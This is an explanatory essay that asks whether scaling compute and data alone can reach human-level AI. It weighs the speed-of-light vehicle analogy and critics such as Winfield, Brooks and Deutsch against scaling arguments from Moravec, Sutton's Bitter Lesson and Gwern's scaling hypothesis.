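# Can Scaling Computers and Data Alone Produce Human-Level Intelligence? The Light-Speed Analogy and the Evidence

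## What is being scaled, and what counts as human-level

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as reading, planning or proving a theorem. Most of its recent progress has come from large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These are neural networks, which learn their abilities from enormous amounts of text and, increasingly, from practice, rather than following rules that people wrote. Developers have used far more computing power for each generation than for the one before, and the models have become much more capable.

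Some argue that bigger and faster computers fed with more data will never think as humans do, just as faster vehicles will never reach the speed of light. Others expect scaling to be enough for machines to match people. Many researchers take a position in between and think that scaling helps but that an idea or two is still missing. Human-level intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability to do the range of mental work people do, at about the standard of a competent person. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes it as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations.

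### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is too.

The network receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Given "She put the kettle on the", for example, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "stove" and the network gave it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. A probability of 50% would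 give a loss of about 0.7, and 100% would give a loss of zero.

The training program then works backwards through the network and finds, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss. It moves each parameter a little in the better direction and goes on to the next batch of text. Any grammar or geography in the finished network is there because it made the next token easier to predict, not because anyone put it in.

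Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining and needs no text to copy. Developers give the model a task whose result they can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests, and let it make many attempts. Successful attempts receive a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The model gets much less feedback than in pretraining, which corrects it at every token, because a long attempt may produce only a single yes or no. But it can find methods that did not appear in its training text. Improvements increasingly come from stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

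Running a model after training also takes computing power. In a late addition to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote that early test results for OpenAI's model o3 suggested that using more computation on each problem might overcome some earlier limits.

### Counting the calculation

The unit for all of this is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. "Compute" is the usual word for the total. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the common shortcut for estimating how much of it a training run takes:

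C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a network takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that pass through the network. The six counts the operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to trace the error back. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula assumes that every parameter takes part in every prediction, so it needs correcting for the many newer networks that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

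Where a company publishes neither number, outsiders can count machines instead. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, by the operations each chip can do per second, and by the share of that capacity the run actually used. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the industry, works in both ways. Its estimates lie behind the figures for OpenAI's models that Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, set out:

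| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | about 300 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | about 140,000 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | over a million times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | over 50 million times |

Other estimates for recent models are similar. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. This figure is closer to an informed guess, but 10²⁷ seems a fair round number for the largest training runs of 2026.

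The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000-fold in all. Genewein and colleagues, who look at the largest training runs of any kind over a decade, give about fourfold a year. OpenAI's training compute has recently grown more slowly than either rate, rising a little under fiftyfold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or about threefold a year.

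Training data has also grown, though more slowly than compute, and the figures for it are poorer. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports, from Stanford University's AI Index of 2025, that the training sets of language models double about every eight months and compute about every five. Over forty months, data would grow by a factor of 32 and compute by a factor of 256. By the formula above, the remaining factor of eight would come from larger models or from training on the same text more than once. Sources differ in how they count repeated data. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts each piece of data once, however often it is reused in training, whereas D in the formula counts every pass. Leading developers now seldom publish token counts, so there is no good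 data figure for 2026 to set beside the 10²⁷.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue about the claim "Computers will never think as we do, however big they get" often mean different things by it.

It can be the claim that no computer of any size, running any program, could have human-level intelligence. That claim has to rest on physics, mathematics or philosophy, and the growth rates of the past eight years have no bearing on it.

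The claim can also be about present methods. In this version, a system with the same network design and training method as today's would still fall short of human-level intelligence, even with a thousand times the compute and data. The word "merely", as in "merely scaling", applies only to this version.

Or it can be the claim that present methods will fall short even if developers enlarge them and keep making the usual steady refinements. Genewein and colleagues report that such refinements have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that most of the gain came from many small steps rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Under this claim, several more years of such refinements will not be enough, and human-level intelligence will first require a different kind of advance.

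The claims differ greatly in strength. If no computer could reach human level, then no improved language model could, and if no improved language model could, then no merely enlarged one could. The reverse does not follow. Someone can think scaling alone is hopeless and still expect AGI within five years from the companies that are scaling, because those companies also change their methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment means making a model behave as intended). GPT-6 Astra's abilities are therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4's methods would have produced with fifty times the compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the result would have been, and quite possibly nobody inside it has run the experiment.

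It is also not always clear whether a development scales a method or changes it. Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long stretches of working before answering. Adding that stage on a large scale changed the method, while spending ten times as much on it a year later was scaling. A claim about "present methods" therefore needs a date. Models that developers trained in another way neither refute nor confirm a 2020 prediction that a larger GPT-3 would never reason reliably.

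The debate is also ambiguous between two claims: that no amount of compute would be enough, and that no amount anyone could build or pay for would be enough. A method that needed 10⁴⁰ FLOP would succeed in principle but be useless in practice. If the largest runs grew steadily fivefold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP, they would take nearly two decades to reach that level, supposing that the money, chips and electricity kept up.

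### What counts as human-level

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with talk of AGI-like qualities, but benchmarks suggested it had many of the usual weaknesses, as Martindale (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The two don't necessarily conflict, because people use "human-level" for at least three different standards.

The most common way to judge whether a machine is human-level is to give people and machines the same wide set of tasks and compare their scores. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and it produces a number. But the result depends on which tasks the testers choose, and an average can hide large differences in ability from one task to another. According to heise online's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models could excel in complex settings yet fail at things as simple as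 counting objects. Such an uneven profile would be very unusual in a person, but it was normal for a language model in early 2026.

A stricter standard is whether the system can do the work people are paid to do, well enough that an employer would accept the result. Jobs include difficulties that tests leave out, such as vague instructions, problems whose important part is unmarked, and work that goes on for weeks. But employment also depends on wages, law and habit, so the number of jobs lost to machines would reflect those things as well as intelligence. Much work is also physical, and the definition of human-level intelligence given above covers only the mental part.

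The remaining standard is the ability to learn new things. On this view, even a large store of skills is only a product of intelligence, and what matters is how little experience a learner needs to pick up a new one. Researchers call this sample efficiency. It is hard to test because the tester has to find something that the training data did not contain. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out while playing, so some kinds of learning during a task are well within reach. Language models still lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A new employee usually becomes more useful over the first few months by learning on the job. A language model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed after release, so it begins each job where it began the last unless someone stores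 notes for it or trains it again.

A system can meet one of these standards and fall short of another. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Most competent people couldn't solve them, so the model is well past human level on that task. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which the company uses to measure knowledge work done at a computer. An employer who had to check every piece of work for the kinds of mistakes that lowered this score could hardly hand over the job. OSWorld 2.0 is only a rough stand-in for employment, but a high mathematics score cannot replace the judgement of someone who has to use the model's work.

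The choice of standard also changes what counts as success for scaling. Larger models improve most easily on fixed tests, and supporters of scaling can point to many benchmarks that are already saturated. If the standard is lasting learning, a model whose parameters never change after release fails at any size, and the question is then whether notes, longer memory and periodic retraining are good enough substitutes. "Human-level" also refers to one competent person, not to the best specialist in every field or to everyone combined. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of people. A machine could prove theorems that had defeated specialists and still fall short of human level because it could not do a departmental secretary's job.

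## The argument from faster vehicles and the speed of light

Computers get faster every year. For a long time vehicles did too, yet nobody expects a better car to reach the speed of light. The comparison is in general circulation and has no known inventor. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Vehicles have become enormously faster over the past two centuries, and computers over the past eighty years.
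2. No amount of further improvement will bring a vehicle to the speed of light, because the obstacle is not a shortage of engine power.
3. The obstacle between computers and human-level intelligence is likewise not a shortage of speed or data.
4. Therefore no amount of further improvement in speed and data will bring computers to human-level intelligence.

This argument challenges an old way of thinking in AI. *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* lists the usual forms: machines are too slow, networks are too small, data is too scarce, or a machine may need a twenty-year childhood, as people do. According to the paper, such arguments have largely been right so far.

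Vehicles are a good counterexample to the common argument that computers are improving so quickly that they are bound to reach human level eventually. Vehicles improved for two centuries and are still not on a path to light speed. Anyone who expects scaling to succeed therefore needs a better reason than the rate of improvement.

Premise 3 is the weak point, because nothing about vehicles supports it. It will seem obvious to someone who thinks the mind does more than calculate, but probably false to someone who thinks the mind is a kind of calculation. The two goals also differ, because no object with mass has ever travelled at the speed of light, while about eight billion human brains already have human-level intelligence.

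The analogy also implies more than many sceptics believe. They often claim only that scaling alone will fail and that researchers need new ideas. But no new idea will get a car to light speed either, so the analogy, taken literally, implies that no method can produce human-level machines.

### Winfield's gulf

The closest published version of this argument is in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, a 2019 book chapter by the roboticist Alan Winfield. He describes a "huge gulf" between the AI of the time, in which each system did one thing well, and a general intelligence that would learn over years and apply its learning to new problems. He thinks this gulf is as wide as the one between current space flight and practical faster-than-light flight, and perhaps wider, because physicists have some candidate designs for a faster-than-light drive that are consistent with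 general relativity, whereas nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

Winfield had used the image before, for a different purpose, in a Guardian article titled *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). He asked readers to suppose that someone might invent faster-than-light travel within a century, and then to imagine hearing every nightmare that could follow from its misuse. He said they would end up wanting to ban the research and forgetting about climate change. He thought people who worried about superintelligent machines were making the same mistake.

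In both places Winfield argues that human-equivalent machines are a long way off, not that they are impossible. His chapter discusses three ways to make one (design it, reverse-engineer the brain, or evolve it in simulation) and estimates how much energy the third would take. He rules out robots smarter than people by 2029, 2039 or 2049, but he gives no law of nature that would rule them out for good. His version is therefore weaker than the four-step argument above, and easier to defend.

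Another of his comparisons applies more directly to scaling. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), he grants that a human-equivalent robot would need a great deal of computing power, but he compares relying on that alone to trying to build a cathedral with only marble. The builders would also need a design and the know-how to carry it out. The later chapter specifies 150,000 tons of marble and adds that the builders would need tools.

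The marble comparison describes conventional software well, because people write every instruction. It fits neural networks less well, because training sets their parameters, so some of the design comes from the computation itself. People who expect scaling to be enough think computation can supply nearly all of the missing design, while Winfield evidently thought it could supply very little.

The gulf has also narrowed since he wrote. His examples of existing AI were chess programs, translation systems and driverless cars, each of which could do only one job. A single model such as GPT-6 Astra now does research-level mathematics, programming and a fair amount of office work. OpenAI built it without a theory of general intelligence, though he had thought the gulf was so wide because no such theory existed.

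### Trees, trucks and steamships

Other critics have used analogies with destinations that people eventually reached by another route. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, compared the field's early successes to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. Each branch brings the climber measurably closer, but the climber can go no higher than the top of the tree. For someone who believes new ideas could succeed where scaling fails, this analogy works better than light speed, because astronauts have reached the moon.

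The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the fullest version of this argument in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares the past decade or so of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to the engines that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, and he expects present AI to change the world as much. But in his analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the moon. A century of improvements to aeroplanes would not get anyone there, because rockets work on different principles.

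Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard the rocket will be to build. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, no one could have worked out whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough to reach the moon. Brooks also admits that he held his beliefs first and found the analogy afterwards. This limits what the analogy can prove, because someone with the opposite beliefs could find an analogy too.

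A reader made a fair objection in a comment under his post. Many useful and instructive systems lie between present AI and human-level AI, while there is not much between the Earth and the moon. Someone who builds those systems may learn what a mind consists of, which they would not learn by climbing a ladder to the moon.

The blogger Scott Alexander has a different reply to people who take comfort in the need for a rocket. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he notes that ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now done that scaling, so if someone invented a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly run it on an enormous stock of computers. On this view, needing a new idea might not cause much delay.

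David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, wrote that hoping to create general intelligence without knowing in detail how it works is like hoping that skyscrapers will learn to fly once they are tall enough. His comparison is harsher than Dreyfus's, because making a building taller brings it no closer to flying. Yet Deutsch is certain that a machine can have general intelligence. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as one likes, and that a brain is a physical object. He thinks it plausible that only one idea is missing, though it "will have to be one of the best ideas ever".

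Two more comparisons come from Mind Matters, the website of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, whose writers hold that machines will never match people. Robert Marks, an engineer and the centre's founding director, tells an old joke in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* (2018). John buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound, drives them to market and sells them at one dollar a pound. As his losses grow, his accountant advises him to get a bigger truck. Marks argues that computers can only calculate, so bigger ones will calculate more but still have no new ideas.

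In the joke, growth can also make matters worse, because John's losses rise with every extra pound he carries. This makes the analogy easier to compare with the record. If language models were like his business, larger ones would be no better than smaller ones, or worse. But the models have become much more capable as developers enlarged them, even if better methods explain part of the improvement. Marks could still be right that calculation has a ceiling, but he would need a different argument to show it.

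Eric Holloway (2021), an electrical and computer engineer at the same centre, has argued that computers are getting faster without getting smarter. In a sequel, Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021), he imagines a sports car and a tractor heading for a cliff. The sports car will go over first, but that doesn't make its driver smarter. He then imagines a supercomputer and a pocket calculator trying to solve x + 2 = 5 by guessing. The supercomputer tries only negative numbers and never finds the answer, while the calculator counts up from zero and finds it on its fourth attempt.

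Holloway concedes that speed helps when the program is heading the right way. If the supercomputer ran the calculator's program, it would find the answer sooner. He believes that only a human programmer can supply the right direction, and he adds an argument from the theory of computation that is meant to rule out human-level machines altogether. But training a neural network also supplies a kind of direction, since every step moves the parameters towards a lower loss. It is not yet known whether a lower loss, or a higher reward in reinforcement learning, leads all the way to human-level intelligence.

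Alexander's own parable, from 2022, is about measuring the wrong thing. In the text preserved in Scene Wiki's *Katja Grace*, a scientist in Victorian Britain wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. He reasons that the moon travels through space, so a ship as big as the moon should too. The largest steamship of 1858, the Great Eastern, is about 200 metres long, and he believes the moon is 350,000 metres across, a tenth of its true size. He concludes that ships must grow by a factor of 1,750, or about 10.8 doublings, and that at one doubling every 18 years, spaceships will arrive in 2052.

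The scientist picked a quantity that is easy to measure, but space travel depended on working out how rockets function. Alexander was discussing a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast human-level AI from the growth of computing power, with a median date in the early 2050s. He also recalled a similar forecast from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, the year he expected computers to match his estimate of the brain's processing power. Computers reached that mark in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear.

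But Alexander did not think the parable was decisive. He wrote that computing power and understanding can partly replace each other. Given vastly more computing power than the world has, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so a clever method reduces the computing power needed for something already possible in principle. Cotra's forecast included steady improvement in methods. In a follow-up of February 2026, carried by the SSC Podcast, Alexander judged that she had been right about scaling but that her date was probably about twenty years too late. Moravec's curve had led him to make the opposite error, expecting too much too soon.

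### When would a vehicle reach the speed of light?

Several people have extrapolated the speed of vehicles. In a May 1961 article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative", the science writer G. Harry Stine plotted top speeds over time and concluded that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds by 1982" (quoted in Sullivan, 1996, *PREDICTION*). In the same article, he expected computers to have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970, a number he put at four billion, and asked whether such machines would think.

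Stine feared that 1982 might be too late a date, according to the writer Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*. He answered the question of fuel with another bad extrapolation, a curve implying that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun generates.

George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, later made a more careful forecast. At a conference, he showed a slide of the top speed of human vehicles on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the speed by the same amount. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, a post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, reproduces the slide. Speeds had risen steadily for a couple of centuries and then stayed flat for decades. Whitesides noted that if speeds began increasing tenfold again as they had before, vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060.

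At the other extreme, Jake Morris (2018), in *Silly Speed*, a tongue-in-cheek student paper, arrived at the year 310,493,610. He used production cars only, from the Benz Velo of 1894, which could do 12 miles per hour, to the Koenigsegg Agera RS of 2017, which reached nearly 278. A straight line fits them remarkably well:

year = (speed in mph + 4080) / 2.16

The three dates differ mainly because the three curves have different shapes. Morris's line adds the same amount every year, about 2.16 miles per hour. At that rate, a car would need about 310 million years to reach the speed of light, which is about 671 million miles per hour. Whitesides's line multiplies speed by the same factor in each period, so the gains keep growing. The choice of curve changes the date even when the data are identical. Between the Benz and the Koenigsegg, top speed grew by an average of 2.6% a year, doubling about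 every 27 years. If it kept doubling at that pace, a production car would reach light speed in about 2590.

Stine's curve was even steeper because the doublings came faster and faster. Suppose that speed doubles in twenty years, then in ten, then in five, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many of these periods add up to only forty years, so the formula makes the curve reach infinity on a definite date, regardless of what any vehicle can do.

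The forecasters also counted different vehicles. Morris counted only cars that customers can buy, and on his trend line such cars break the sound barrier in 2253. A jet-powered car, Thrust SSC, had already broken it in 1997. A two-century record of the fastest vehicle of any kind has to switch from horses to trains, aircraft and spacecraft. Broderick complains that Stine's curves joined up "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Such a curve already includes the effect of past inventions, so anyone who extends it is assuming that more inventions will come.

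The same ambiguity affects AI. A curve of leading models' abilities since 2018 includes the effects of changes in method, so extending it does not forecast what scaling alone would achieve. That forecast would need data more like Morris's, with one method scaled up repeatedly, and nobody has published such a series up to the model sizes of 2026.

Kelly bet against vehicles reaching light speed this century. He also pointed out that the technologies that keep doubling quickly mostly handle information, while those that depend on energy, such as transport and batteries, improve far more slowly. This is a reason to distrust the comparison between vehicles and computers. Accelerating a ton of metal to a given speed takes a fixed minimum of energy, but engineers have repeatedly cut the energy needed for one calculation, and a calculation is just as good when a smaller device performs it.

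### Speeds that stopped rising

Air resistance and cost stopped vehicles from getting faster long before the speed of light could matter. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at around 600 miles per hour. Airliners designed half a century later are slightly slower, because air resistance climbs steeply near the speed of sound and airlines preferred to save fuel. Concorde showed that faster travel was technically possible by carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few people could afford the tickets.

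Regulation is part of the explanation, since the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the ban did not apply to military aircraft, and the speed record for a crewed jet has stood since an American spy plane set it in 1976.

Processor speeds followed a similar pattern. A computer's clock sets the pace at which its processor works through its steps. Intel's leading chip ran at 16 million ticks a second in 1985 and at 3.8 billion in 2004, nearly 240 times as fast. Over the next twenty years, the clock speed of the fastest desktop chips rose only about another 60%. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and a chip's heat output rises with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage. Manufacturers found that the extra speed no longer justified the cooling it required.

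Charts of airliner speeds in 1965 and of clock speeds in 2003 showed no sign that those speeds would level off. They did so because costs and buyers' preferences changed, and the charts tracked neither. AI could also level off for economic reasons, without reaching any fundamental limit.

Journeys stopped getting shorter when airliners stopped getting faster, but total computing power kept growing after processor clock speeds levelled off, because manufacturers put more processors side by side. OpenAI's training compute has risen enormously since GPT-1, in years when clock speeds hardly moved. "Faster computers" is therefore a poor description of what AI developers have been scaling, since they have mostly used more computers.

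The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record in 1969, when they travelled at about 11 kilometres per second on their way back from the moon. That is less than 0.004% of the speed of light. The history of vehicles is therefore good evidence that improvement can stall, but no vehicle has yet been held back by the speed of light, and the evidence for that limit comes from physics.

### Why light speed is a barrier

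In Isaac Newton's mechanics there is no top speed. The energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so twice the speed takes four times the energy. A large enough supply of energy would buy any speed at all. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, gives a different formula:

kinetic energy = (γ − 1)mc²

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. For a car on a motorway, v²/c² is almost zero and γ is almost exactly 1, so the result is practically the same as Newton's. As v approaches c, v²/c² approaches 1, the square root approaches zero and γ grows without limit.

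For a 1,000-kilogram car at nine-tenths of the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.81, which leaves 0.19 under the root and makes γ about 2.29. The car's mc² is 9 × 10¹⁹ joules, and multiplying it by γ − 1, or 1.29, gives a kinetic energy of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. The table compares the energy needed to reach this and other speeds with the energy humanity used in 2010, which Winfield puts at 539 exajoules, or 5.39 × 10²⁰ joules.

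| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy of a 1,000 kg car | Time in which humanity used as much energy in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.005 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ J | about 7 hours |
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ J | about 11 weeks |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ J | about 1 year |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 6.3 × 10²¹ J | about 12 years |
| 0.999999c | 707 | 6.3 × 10²² J | about 118 years |

Going from 0.99c to 0.9999c makes the car 1% faster and takes more than eleven times the energy. Going from there to 0.999999c adds only about a hundredth of a per cent to the speed and takes about ten times more energy again. The energy grows without limit as the car approaches c, so no engine or fuel could get it to that speed. Broderick applied the same physics to Stine's forecast and estimated that a 100-ton starship at 0.9999c would carry more than 220 million megatons of energy. The formula gives about 150 million, a difference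 too small to make the forecast plausible.

Particle accelerators routinely run into this barrier. The Large Hadron Collider, the ring-shaped accelerator near Geneva, receives protons already moving at more than 99.999% of the speed of light. It raises their energy about fifteenfold, but their speed increases by only about 650 metres per second, or roughly 0.0002%.

Showing that intelligence has a similar barrier would require a comparable relation, in which the computing required grows without limit as a machine approaches human level. The vehicle analogy cannot establish whether mathematics or physics provides one. Optimists about scaling have no law of comparable standing either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stressed in Fortune (2025) that the scaling laws of AI are not universal laws like gravity. They are observations, like the long run of doublings in chip production, and might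 not hold forever.

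## The case that more computing power and data will be enough

Optimists about scaling can't cite a law of nature, so they argue from other evidence. The human brain does a finite amount of computing, which people can estimate and compare with what machines can do. In several branches of AI, fairly simple programs running on a great deal of hardware have beaten programs built on experts' knowledge.

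### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010 depended on an estimate of the brain's processing power, and ten years later he published another. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do some of the same work. The retina picks out edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

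1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

That is 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scales this up to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's shakiest step is multiplying by the brain's size relative to the retina's. He also puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count instead would make his answer a hundred times smaller. Size may well be the better guide, since neurons in the brain tend to have many more connections than those in the retina.

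Moravec uses chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov's brain used its computing power at about one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, which Moravec finds plausible. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison gives his estimate little support.

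In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his target. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted anyone would use one for work that any person could do. Human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling roughly every year, and he expected hardware at that price in the 2020s.

Moravec's forecast of processing speed was almost exactly right. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second. A floating-point operation is not quite the same as an instruction, but the two are close enough for an estimate this rough. The price also fits, since $2,000 in 2025 bought about what $1,000 did in 1998. But the card has only about a three-thousandth of the memory Moravec expected a brain-sized machine to need, which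 was 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections.

Later estimates of the brain's speed are mostly higher. In a 2020 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and neural networks, put the figure at around 10¹⁶.

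These are speeds, whereas the cost of training a model is a total. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so multiplying each speed by a billion gives a rough figure for all the computing a brain does while its owner grows up and learns a job:

| Estimate | Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years at that speed (FLOP) | First OpenAI model to use more in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
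| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | GPT-3.5 (2022) |
| Cannell | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | none so far |

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all fell well short of human level. Either the brain does more computing than the lower three estimates suggest, or those models used computing power much less effectively than the brain does.

### Where the program comes from

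That difficulty leads to the standard objection to forecasts like Moravec's, which is that a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program. Cannell himself gives the example of mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which he estimates used about 5 × 10²⁸ operations between 2018 and 2022. That is 5,000 times his estimate for thirty years of a human brain, but it produced no intelligence.

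Supporters of scaling reply that nobody has to write the program, because training finds it. Moravec saw this happening in software that reads printed text. When ordinary computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programmers hand-designed detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. He expected large computers at the factory to do the learning and robots to receive copies of the result. Similarly, AI companies now train a model once and then run many copies.

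He also had a biological argument. The human genome contains a few billion bits of information. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections holds a byte, the genome could specify less than one part in 10,000 of what an adult brain stores. The rest must come from growth and experience, so the part programmers would have to supply could be quite small.

But a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The reply works only if the learning methods people already have, or will soon have, are good enough.

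### The Bitter Lesson

In his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin".

His explanation is that the computing power available to a researcher hardly changes over the few years of a research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works, and researchers find it satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a slightly longer period much more of it becomes available. Programs full of human knowledge tend to be complicated and poorly suited to using the extra power. Their performance levels off, and a simpler method that can use the power overtakes them.

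Sutton gives four cases:

- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves and replies, and many of those researchers complained that this was mere brute force.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later. Here the winning programs also played against themselves and learned to judge how promising a position was.
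- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical programs that did far more calculation beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Vision.** Researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features from images perform much better.

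He names search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation. He thinks the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, are endlessly complicated, so programmers should build only methods that can discover these contents, rather than try to put them in themselves.

This is good evidence against building expert knowledge into machines, but weaker evidence that present methods will reach human level, because in each case somebody had to invent or adapt a method before the computing power was useful. Speech recognition needed a suitable statistical model, and Go needed a way to learn from self-play. Designers even built a little human knowledge into modern vision networks, namely the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton doesn't say when AI will reach human level or how much computing power that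 would take, and he has since become a critic of language models.

### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but almost the same design. He had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued roughly in line with formulas fitted to smaller models. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to do so.

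In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen separates a strong version of the idea from a weak one. The strong version is that "once we find a scalable architecture", people can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. The weak version, which he attributes to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the brain's components one by one, though each will work better at a larger size.

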